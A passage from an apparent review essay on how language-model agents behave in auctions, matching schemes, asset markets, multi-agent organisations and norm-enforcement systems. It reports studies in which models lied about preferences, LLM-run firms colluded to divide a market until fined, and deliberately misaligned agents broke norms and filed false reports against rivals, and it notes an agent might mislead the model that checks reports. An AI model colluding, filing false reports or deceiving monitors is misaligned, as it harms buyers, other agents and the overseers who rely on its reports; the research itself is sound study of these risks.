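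When GPT-5 mini made all the decisions, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising on the last day. Lotfi and colleagues see this as a departure from the equilibrium price of 15 cents. But supply equals demand at any price between 10 and 20 cents, so the rise moved money from buyers to sellers without reducing the total gains.

Language models do not always outperform simple rules. *BLAST* (2026) compared them with a fixed rule of thumb in simulated trading of radio frequencies. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the models reached 64.9 per cent efficiency in one scenario, against 55.4 for the rule of thumb. In another, they reached 71 per cent, against 75. Shah and colleagues (2025) studied language models in several other common auction formats, though only as buyers.

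Random choice is also a useful standard for judging a single trader's skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models pick American shares at historical prices in 91 runs. Their picks did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same sector. The agents bought companies with good news, but earned just as much when Wang withheld the headlines.

### When traders know too much

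Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in a smaller double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader named one price and could not revise it. The exchange then paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest and so on, and stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the ask.

In one version, the traders knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew every value and cost exactly. The additional information made several models much less efficient:

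| Model | Efficiency when traders know the rankings | Efficiency when traders know all values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

The six traders in the running example show how this can happen. Suppose everyone knows all six values and costs. The buyer with a value of 10 knows that one seller's cost is only 2, so she bids 3. That seller knows that she would pay up to 10, so he asks 9. If nobody else bids more than 3 or asks less than 9, there are no trades and the whole surplus of 12 is lost. Hayek was impressed by how little traders need to know, and these traders would have done better if they had not known each other's values and costs.

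More information can raise or lower efficiency, depending on the model. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact knowledge of each other's values reduced efficiency from 98 to 91 per cent for GPT-6 Sol but raised it from 72 to 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Some models used the information to find better exchanges, while others used it to demand a larger share. A market designer who doesn't know which models will take part therefore can't tell how much information to reveal.

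Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 70 per cent efficiency in Smith's market but reached 97 per cent in the other market, where it had one attempt and knew the rankings. The comparison is loose because the two markets differed in size and information as well as in their rules. But having a single attempt may have helped, since it kept the model from changing its price a cent at a time.

### Letting a program make the match

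Matching schemes assign things that have no price, such as places at state schools or kidneys for transplant. They collect rankings and follow a fixed procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five such schemes against free negotiation between language models.

The best-known scheme is deferred acceptance. Suppose Ana and Ben both want school X most, and Cal wants school Y. School X prefers Ben to Ana, and school Y prefers Ana to Cal. In the first round, X provisionally accepts Ben and rejects Ana, while Y provisionally accepts Cal. Ana then applies to her second choice, Y, which accepts her and drops Cal, who goes to school Z. The result is stable because no applicant and school both prefer each other to their current match.

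Under the older Boston scheme, acceptances are final immediately. Cal keeps his place at Y, and Ana ends up at Z because she honestly put X first. If she had pretended to like Y best, she would have got into Y. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant can never gain by lying about her preferences.

Hoshino and colleagues used five applicants and five places, with either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash making the decisions. They tried five sets of preferences in three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew the others' preferences, which makes it easier to find a lie that leads to a better match. In free negotiation, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. The software either paired them at random in each round or let applicants choose whom to approach.

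Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86 per cent of runs in every combination, compared with at most 60 per cent for negotiation in random pairs. Another scheme, in which applicants choose in random order, produced an efficient result in at least 99 per cent of runs, compared with at most 46 per cent for random pairs. A result is efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse.

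Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to approach. It reached 99 or 100 per cent stability in three combinations, and with one set of preferences 84 to 93 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs were efficient. But this form of negotiation was unreliable, with most results below 70 per cent for both stability and efficiency.

The models also reported their preferences honestly more often than people do:

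| Scheme | Honest reports by models | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The second scheme cancels some applicants' priorities when those priorities block others without helping the applicants who hold them, and applicants can sometimes gain by lying. The first two rows compare similar markets with the same instructions. The comparison in the last row is less reliable because the human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

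An agent in these schemes only has to copy out its true ranking from its instructions, but if it gets this wrong, the scheme fails. Suppose all five schools rank the applicants in the same order and every applicant submits a random list. Deferred acceptance then makes each of the 120 possible assignments equally likely. Only one of them is stable, so the scheme succeeds in 0.8 per cent of runs. An honest list serves the same purpose as the no-loss constraint in a double auction, because it gives the institution the agent's private information.

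Honesty also depended on more than incentives. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants swap priorities, applicants can never gain by lying, yet Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Under the Boston scheme, the models often lied and usually gained by it. Across all the experiments, 60 per cent of results were efficient in the job setting and 67 per cent in both school settings, although the problems were identical.

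Hoshino and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning sometimes included the names of a scheme and its best strategy, although the instructions did not. The schemes were probably in the models' training data. This is useful to anyone who uses a well-documented scheme, but it makes the results a weaker guide to how models would behave under a new one.

### Prices that depend on forecasts

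Unlike the prices of the goods in Smith's market, a share's price depends partly on what people expect others to pay. Human traders often produce bubbles even when they can all work out what a share is worth. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether older language models also produce bubbles. In the experiment, a share paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period, cash earned 5 per cent interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. The share was therefore worth 14 throughout.

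Each market had 20 copies of one model and ran for 30 periods. The typical distance between price and value (the root of the mean squared difference) was 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 with GPT-4o and 5.1 with GPT-3.5. It was about 21 in comparable markets of people. When Henning and colleagues mixed six models in one market, the price stayed close to the value of 14 in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the third.

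Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied 15 models in a market without any trading. Six agents forecast the next price, and a formula sets the current one:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the share is worth. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an exaggerated forecast nearly comes true. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the eventual price, regardless of what the share is worth.

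In markets with six copies of the same model, four of the 15 models produced a bubble in every run, and a fifth did so in 40 per cent of runs. A bubble meant a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Three other models kept the price at or very close to 60. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Since the rules were the same in every case, stability depended on the forecasters.

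Whether a bubble formed also depended on the mix of models. Saxena and colleagues ran the market 50 times with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. About half the runs produced a bubble, sometimes after a long calm period.

Models that forecast 60 when grouped with their own copies behaved differently when grouped with other models. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that always formed bubbles, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and began to anticipate the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 mini in the same position. The scoring rule rewarded Gemini for following the bubble, but its forecasts made the price swings larger, whereas GPT-5 mini's more cautious forecasts made them smaller.

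## Experiments that vary both the rules and the model

To test whether rules make up for weaker agents, a researcher has to compare scores for every combination of at least two sets of rules and two levels of agent capability. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did something like this with language models, mostly on puzzles and office tasks rather than in markets.

### How to read the four scores

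The invented scores below show three patterns that such an experiment could find:

| Pattern | Model | Poor rules | Good rules | Gain from good rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Weak | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| | Strong | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Substitution | Weak | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| | Strong | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Complementarity | Weak | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| | Strong | 45 | 80 | 35 |

When the effects are additive, good rules are worth the same to both models. Under substitution they are worth less to the strong model, which can already do most of what the rules do. Under complementarity they are worth more to it, perhaps because only a strong model can follow a complicated procedure. Statisticians call the difference between the two gains the interaction:

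interaction = gain for the strong model − gain for the weak model

Here it is 0, −25 and +30.

A trade-off between rules and intelligence is different from a negative interaction. All three patterns in the table contain a trade-off, because the weak model under good rules matches the strong model under poor ones. None shows independence, because the strong model still scores higher under good rules.

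Scores also have a maximum, and this alone can produce a negative interaction. Suppose a checking rule halves every model's errors. A model that was right 40 per cent of the time is now right 70 per cent of the time, and one that was right 90 per cent of the time is now right 95 per cent. The rule adds 30 points in the first case and 5 in the second, although it removes the same proportion of errors. A trade-off does not depend on the scale in this way, because it depends only on which of two scores is higher. Neither does a finding that a rule helps one model and harms another.

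### A small model with rules against a large one without

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, studied groups that fail even though their members have the information they need. This can happen in several ways:

- The evidence never reaches whoever makes the decision.
- The group accepts false reports, or counts one mistake several times because several members repeat it.
- The shared record goes out of date, or members lie for private gain.
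- The record is accurate, but the decision-maker cannot use it in the form in which it arrives.

One experiment used puzzles with 12 possible answers and 16 cards, each holding a clue such as "the answer is neither K nor E". Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each received four cards, too few to solve the puzzle, and copied out the clues. The system checked each copied clue against the original card and pooled the valid ones in a table, and a fifth call to the model chose the answer. For comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times as large, had the same cards and number of calls but no such procedure. Over 50 puzzles, the small model with the procedure scored 58 percentage points higher.

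The procedure worked only if the workers covered enough of the cards:

| Workers and cards | Decisive clues covered | Puzzles the pooled table settled | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers with 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers with 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers with 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weak model with good rules beat the strong model without them, so there is a trade-off between rules and model strength. But the puzzle was well suited to the rule. Once the table settles the answer, little reasoning is left, and a short program could finish the job. The strong model cannot show its strength if it struggles because the clues are never brought together in one place.

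*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) simply let five copies of the same small Llama model discuss which of four candidates to choose. All five knew four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also knew two of six further facts that favoured the right one. After three rounds of discussion, they chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy with all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6 per cent of the problems. The tasks differ, so the comparison with Han's puzzle is loose, but it suggests that his requirement to copy out every card made agents share information that they would not reliably share through conversation alone.

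Han also tested groups given bad evidence. When some of the pooled records were invalid, checking them raised accuracy to 100 per cent, while models that reasoned repeatedly over the unchecked records scored 0. Guessing would have scored higher, so the bad records must have led the models towards particular wrong answers. In another task, where several reports repeated the same misleading clue, the small model with a checking rule beat the large model without one by 68 points.

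### Breaking the rule to see whether it was responsible

Extra structure might improve a score for reasons unrelated to the rule, for instance because the model spends longer on the problem. Han therefore compared working rules with versions that kept every step but spoiled the information on which the rule relied. In a task where public credentials told the group which agents were experts, the broken version had credentials that were no guide to expertise. Han credits a rule only with the difference:

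effect of the rule = gain with the working version − gain with the broken version

A separate experiment kept the conversation fixed and varied only which reports the group accepted. One report was in the correct format but misstated a clue. Checking reports against the original clues gave 50 points more than checking their format. Removing the false report in advance gave another 7 points. The final model received exactly the same prompt in both cases, so those 7 points must be chance, and they indicate how noisy results from 30 puzzles are.

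The effect of a shared record of changing facts was 15 points with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 15 with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 30 with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only the last effect was clearly above zero. So the results don't match what substitution would predict, which is that the rule helps the weakest model most.

In Han's work on dishonest agents, simple simulated agents could each report what they had observed or invent a report for private gain. Without audits, the group was right 26.5 per cent of the time. Auditing one report in ten raised this to 53.5 per cent, while giving the agents better private information without audits raised it to about 40 per cent. When auditors could not recognise an invented report, punishments of four different sizes made no difference, because the simulation punishes only violations that an auditor detects. Llama and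 Mistral models put in the agents' place reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not test whether audits would restrain a dishonest language model.

### When a stronger model does not need the rule

Han next tested whether better models could do without the rules. Three models had to work out for themselves which facts were current, which agents were experts and which reports to trust. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from the working rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit in any of the three tasks.

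This looks like substitution, and it is enough evidence to decide whether to build these particular rules. But Claude might still benefit from rules on harder versions of the tasks, since a model that already scores 100 per cent has no room to improve. Each result also came from only ten runs. The small Llama model beat the large one on different tasks, so these results do not show whether Claude could also do without the procedure for pooling clues.

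Together with the Qwen results, they suggest that a rule's value need not fall steadily as models improve. The shared record added 15 points for the smallest model, 30 for a much larger one and none for Claude. A weak model may be unable to use a record that helps a middling model and that a strong model can reconstruct. This is only a guess, because there were so few runs. A two-by-two table could not show such a pattern, because it compares only two levels of capability.

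A trained component can replace a rule too. Han compared three ways to choose passages for 300 questions that each required facts from several passages. A fixed rule that followed links between named people, places and things beat a keyword search by 13.5 points at finding the necessary passages, and a model trained to rank passages beat the fixed rule by 7 points. But finding better evidence did not guarantee better answers. Given the same evidence, models answered 6.7 points less accurately from the linked format than from the passages in plain order.

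### Seven governments and three models

Han built each task around a particular failure. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) used general office tasks to test seven ways of organising agents, each modelled on a historical government. In the Tang China version, a planner drafts a proposal, a gatekeeper approves it or sends it back, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. In the Edo Japan version, a coordinator divides the work among four domains, and no gatekeeper reviews the plan. The American version has five gates, and a rejection at any of them ends the task. The Athenian version has seven voters, and the other three versions pass work along a chain.

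Fei and colleagues ran every organisation with three models, and compared them with a single agent. These are the average scores on PinchBench, a set of 23 tasks such as managing a calendar or drafting an email:

| Organisation | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Qin and Han China | 79.5% | 30.2% | 65.3% |
| Soviet Union | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |
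| Mongol Empire | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Tang China | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| United States | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Edo Japan | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Athens | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

The gap between the best and worst score is 57 points for MiniMax, 59 for Kimi and 61 for Gemini. MiniMax's worst score came from the single agent, and the gap among the seven organisations alone is 45 points.

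The Tang organisation raised MiniMax's score by 57 points, left Kimi's unchanged and lowered Gemini's by 37. Rescaling the scores cannot remove this reversal. A review rule helps only if the agents can satisfy the reviewer, which explains why Kimi's score did not rise. Its gatekeeper rejected proposals as many as 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before the gatekeeper approved anything.

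These results are strong evidence against independence, since the same rules led to 88 per cent with one model and 27 per cent with another. They also show a trade-off between rules and model. Gemini scored twice as high as MiniMax when each worked alone, but MiniMax under the Tang rules beat Gemini working alone by 24 points.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the best organisation changes with a model's capability. It does change with the model, but capability may not be the reason. Kimi had the lowest average score of the three models on PinchBench and the highest on ClaweBench, a second set of 104 longer tasks, so the experiment does not establish which model is the most capable.

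The size of the gaps also depended on the tasks. On ClaweBench, each model's best and worst scores differed by only 8 to 12 points. Some of this may be chance, because Fei and colleagues ran each combination once. If a model's score on a task typically varies by 0.3 from run to run, on a scale from 0 to 1, its average over ClaweBench's 104 tasks would vary by about 3 points. The best and worst of eight equally good organisations would then usually be about 8 points apart. On PinchBench's 23 tasks, the same variation would produce a gap of about 18 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gaps of around 60 there.

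The trade-off on PinchBench did not appear on the longer tasks either. On ClaweBench, Gemini scored at most 25 per cent under any organisation, whereas MiniMax reached 45 per cent working alone.

### Better organisation or more computing

An organisation with several agents usually does more computing than a single agent. MiniMax used about 9,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task when it worked alone and 92,000 under the Tang rules, so its 57-point gain could come partly from the extra computing. Gemini's 24-point gain under the Edo rules is harder to explain this way, because the organisation used fewer tokens per task (216,000) than the single agent (241,000).

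Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers a debate could have paid for. In a debate with K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads the others' last messages, this number is:

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, counting both question and answer. With five agents, three rounds and r at 0.2, the debate makes 15 calls but uses as many tokens as 23 separate answers. A fair comparison would therefore be a vote among 23 answers from one model.

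Whether a group of agents appears to outperform a single model can depend on what the group is compared with. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, models were right 67 per cent of the time with one answer and 71.5 per cent after a debate among five agents. A simple vote among the agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies, including this one, and found 123 cases in which a group of agents had beaten a single answer. In 53 of them, the group did not beat a vote or a similar method. He chose the studies himself and most were already sceptical of agent groups, so the proportion may be lower in the field as a whole.

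Fan and colleagues' test gives the group and the single agent the same resources, but matching all of them is hard, because two systems that use the same number of tokens can still differ in calls, money and time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that a comparison can be informative without an exact match. If a single agent does at least as well as the group with no more resources, the group has no advantage. If the group beats a single agent that had at least as many resources, extra resources can't explain its advantage over that agent.

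### When one agent is already good enough

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a general relationship between organisation and capability. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using up to nine models on each of six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. In one kind of group, the agents worked separately and the system joined their results. In the other three, they worked under a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both.

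| Tasks | Single agent | Group with a coordinator | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 28% | 35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 62% | 66% |

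Groups did well at financial analysis because agents could research regulation, company filings and operations separately. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, might take three moves, each dependent on the one before. When a coordinator divided these moves among three agents, two of them had nothing useful to do, and their messages took up computation that the third could have used.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to all the results. It contains a negative interaction between the number of agents and a single agent's score, so additional agents help less when one agent already does well. They estimate that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. We would expect this pattern from substitution, but there are reasons to doubt the 45 per cent threshold.

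The table shows little sign of such a threshold. A single agent scored below 45 per cent on three kinds of task, but a group helped much on only one of them, financial analysis. On office tasks, a single agent scored well above 45 per cent, yet the best group still did better. The 45 per cent figure also depends on the formula's estimate of how the number of agents affects performance in general, and that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

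Luck could also create part of the pattern, because each score for software and command-line tasks rests on only 20 tasks. If a single agent gets lucky, its score is too high and the group's gain looks too small, while bad luck makes the gain look too large. High single-agent scores would then go with small gains even if groups helped every model equally.

The formula predicted 37 per cent of the variation in the scores Kim and colleagues had held back for testing. A simpler formula that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents predicted 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the held-back combinations, so it may be more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting its score.

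Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same maximum number of reasoning steps, but the groups used between 58 and 515 per cent more tokens. The groups' losses in Minecraft are convincing because they came despite this extra computing. Their success at financial analysis may be partly due to the extra tokens. The study supports a trade-off at most for work that divides easily. It does not support a floor, because the Minecraft score fell from 57 per cent with a single agent to 17 per cent with the worst kind of group.

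### Identical networks, different behaviour

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for rules over intelligence, in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. They argue that how agents are connected limits groups of agents, not how capable the agents are. They started from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply.

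The main experiment with language models used 22 models from ten companies. Copies of one model discussed whether everyone should number their arguments and state a confidence level in technical discussions. In some runs, the agents met in random groups of two, three or five. In others, the same agent took part in every discussion. An agent counted as having adopted the norm if it rated its support above 50 out of 100 after eight rounds.

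Lu and colleagues measured how evenly agents took part. Their score is 1 if all the members of a discussion belong to the same number of discussions, and lower if one member belongs to far more than the others. Within each round of experiments, the score for a given arrangement was practically the same for all 22 models. They take this as evidence that the effect of the network is universal.

It follows largely from the set-up, because the experimenters decided who joined which discussion and the score depends only on that, not on what the models write. With eight agents, the fixed agent belongs to two discussions per round and everyone else to one. With 100 agents, it belongs to 25. For pairs, the reported score is exactly 0 for every model, but the formula applies only to discussions with at least three members. Lu and colleagues mark the score as not applicable for an email network made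 up entirely of pairs, so the 0 is probably a default value.

The models could influence adoption of the norm, which ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4 under the same conditions. This is strong evidence against independence. Lu and colleagues reply that the network determines which outcomes are possible and the model determines which one occurs. That may be true, but it can't be tested with a score that no model could have changed.

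They also ran 1,040 simulations with simple programs in place of language models. When 5 per cent of the programs started with the norm, it spread to 91 per cent in pairs but only 2 per cent in groups of three. With 15 per cent at the start, it reached 97 per cent in groups of three. The simulation does show a sudden jump, but the programs also followed different rules for adopting the norm. In pairs, one supporter was enough for another program to adopt it, while groups required a majority. The simulation therefore does not separate the effect of the network from the effect of how easily programs adopt the norm.

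### Capability in a commons

A shared resource could produce the opposite of substitution. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a commons. According to Fei and colleagues, GovSim showed that agents needed explicit institutional mechanisms to cooperate.

The earlier example of a commons with 11 users, in which each act of taking costs the others 2 in total, shows how rules and capability might interact here. Suppose taking is worth 3 to a user a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. One kind of user takes whenever it is profitable. The other is equally likely to take or abstain when taking is profitable, and never takes at a loss. The average change in the group's total, each time a user has the chance to take, is:

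| | No charge | Charge of 2 for taking |
|---|---|---|
| Takes half the time when it is profitable | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Always takes when it is profitable | −0.50 | +0.25 |

The user who is better at making a profit does twice as much damage without the charge and twice as much good with it. The rule therefore becomes more useful and more necessary as agents become more capable.

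## Rules stated to AI agents and rules enforced on them

A charge for using the commons works only if somebody collects it. Suppose the charge is still 2, but the collector catches only some of the users who take, and everyone knows what share. If the collector catches 60 per cent, taking costs 1.20 on average, so a user who would gain 1 abstains. If the collector catches 40 per cent, taking costs 0.80 on average, and the same user takes. For users who take whenever it is profitable, lowering the share caught from 60 to 40 per cent reduces the average effect on the group's total from +0.25 to −0.50, which is the same as with no charge.

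These users are equally selfish at both rates of collection. The group's good results depend on its rule and can vanish if somebody changes, misapplies or stops enforcing it. Setting the charge at 0.50 by mistake, for example, would be as bad as abolishing it. Nobody could discover this by testing one user alone, because taking harms nobody when there is only one user.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most AI safety methods were developed for single systems. A model that passes safety tests on its own may still do harm in a group whose rules fail. To find out how much a group relies on a rule, an experimenter has to run the same agents with and without it.

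### Instructions, checks and penalties

Suppose a company limits its marketing agent to 100 emails a day. The company can write the limit in the model's prompt, set its mail server to refuse the 101st email, or check the records later and suspend the agent for a week if it sent too many.

| Kind of rule | What has to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | The model understands the rule and follows it | The model misreads the rule, or its other goals outweigh it |
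| Check before the action takes effect | Software recognises a forbidden action in time | Each action looks acceptable, but together they do harm |
| Penalty afterwards | Someone detects violations, and agents change their behaviour to avoid the penalty | Detection is too rare, the penalty is too small, or nobody can undo the harm |

Language models have made it more common to give agents rules as instructions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes older systems of software agents in which designers wrote norms as formal code, and monitoring programs could fine or exclude agents that broke them. A language-model agent tends to receive its norms in ordinary language and has to apply them to itself.

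The technical standards for messages between agents do not replace that monitoring, because an agent can follow them and still lie. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine of these standards, which govern the format, order and meaning of messages. It lists policy enforcement among the open research problems.

### An experiment on dividing a market

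*Institutional AI* compares instruction and enforcement most directly. It uses Cournot competition, a model in which firms decide at the same time how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises.

Two firms, each run by a language model, could make up to 100 units per round, divided as they liked between two products. This experiment replicates a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while the other had the reverse costs. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output.

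If each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other does, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The firms earn more if they divide the market and each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only:

| Per round | Both firms make both products | Each firm makes one product |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 63.33 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' gains | 2,689 | 1,800 |
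| Total gains | 5,578 | 5,400 |

Each firm could earn another 200 for one round by making 20 units of its rival's product, so the market stays divided only if both firms hold back. Checking individual decisions would not prevent this division, because a firm may have good reasons to make only product A, and the harm comes from what both firms do over many rounds.

*Institutional AI* compared three conditions:

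- The firms had no rule against collusion.
- Each firm's prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned of possible monitoring but set no penalties.
- A program examined the firms' output after every round and could warn, fine or suspend them. Fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could regain good standing by spreading their output.

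The main measure rated collusion on a five-point scale from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with competitive play. Complete division of the market counted as severe. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairs of models drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs were identical models and three were mixed.

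| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the collusion scale | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs rated severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average for all six line-ups. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and its effect varied by model. Under it, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

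### What the enforcement did

*Institutional AI* explains the result by deterrence. Breaking a rule does not pay if

p × S ≥ gain from breaking the rule

where p is the probability of a penalty and S is its expected size. Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round. A fine of 35 per cent takes 630 of its profit of 1,800, which cancels the gain if the program catches at least 56 per cent of violations. At the top rate, catching 20 per cent is enough.

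But the threat of a fine did not initially deter most firms. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Firms seem to have broken the rule, received warnings or fines, and then changed course.

The experiment also can't show how much of the change the fines caused. Under enforcement, each firm received a notice every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice to "diversify across commodities". The firms with the written prohibition received the same general text throughout. No group received the personal notices without the fines, so more specific and frequent instructions might explain part of the improvement. The researchers also tried several versions of the enforcement system before choosing one, but they don't describe a similar search for the best wording of the prohibition.

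Another problem is that the collusion scale is built from the two quantities the program fined firms for, specialisation and concentration. A firm could improve its score by making a little of everything, whether or not buyers benefited. In the table of costs and prices above, dividing the market reduces buyers' gains by a third but total gains by only 3 per cent, because each firm then makes what it can make most cheaply. Total profit fell by 16 per cent under enforcement, but the fines may account for some of that. The prices buyers paid would be better evidence.

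The result still counts strongly against relying on a written prohibition alone, at least for these models in this market. The evidence for enforcement supports monitoring, notices and fines used together, not fines alone.

Fines also achieve nothing if auditors cannot recognise a violation, as in Han's simulation of dishonest agents. In another of Han's tests, a language model answered questions from records supplied by simulated agents. Auditing a quarter of the agents' reports raised the model's accuracy from 47 to 80 per cent.

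### When agents report each other

A large system may have too many agents for a central authority to watch, so it may have to rely on them to report one another. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this kind of reporting in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Every agent's prompt contained the norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Agents could report violations, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the run.

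Half the agents were bad actors. Some were models that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others were prompted to win at all costs, in some cases by abusing the reports. The first group broke the norms much more often than similar models trained on good advice and secure code, although both had the same instructions to follow the norms.

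At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The trained bad actors began filing false reports against their competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot settings the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same bad actors mostly reported accurately, probably because an agent that overfishes hurts everyone else, including other bad actors. But when bad actors were prompted to win at all costs, false reports led to the removal of most of the agents on the lake within three rounds.

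Ye and Steinhardt then kept reporting and removal but changed how the system judged a report. A small language model could check it first. The system could also remove anyone whose report failed the check, or it could give each agent a reputation that determined how much its reports counted. In the most reliable version, each false report costs more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, an agent with v confirmed and f false reports has a reputation of

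(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

For comparison, a simpler version gives true and false reports equal weight:

| Reports so far | Reputation with equal weights | Reputation with rising penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 true, 1 false | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5 true, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 0.67. One report from a new agent is enough, but agents with a reputation of 0.13 would need to make six. With equal weights, an agent can keep lying as long as it mixes in enough true reports, whereas rising penalties make its reputation keep falling.

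The best way to judge reports depended on the bad actors. In this table, a score of 1 means that the system was no better at removing violators than a random choice would be, and higher scores are better:

| What happens after a report | Chatbots, trained bad actors | Chatbots, bad actors told to abuse reports | Lowest score in 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
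| Check, then remove violators | 1.89 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and also remove false accusers | 0.72 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| Check, using reputations with rising penalties | 2.39 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

Removing false accusers works extremely well when false reports reveal the bad actors. It does worse than chance against the trained bad actors, because good agents also make mistakes and are removed for them. Against bad actors told to abuse reports, the last method scored much lower than removing false accusers, but it stayed well above chance in every combination. It is therefore the sensible choice for a designer who doesn't know which agents to expect, though a cleverer agent might learn to mislead the model that does the checking.

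These scores measure which agents the system removed, not whether the remaining agents behaved better. The system can improve a group without changing any of its members, just as Alchian's market can by eliminating failing firms.

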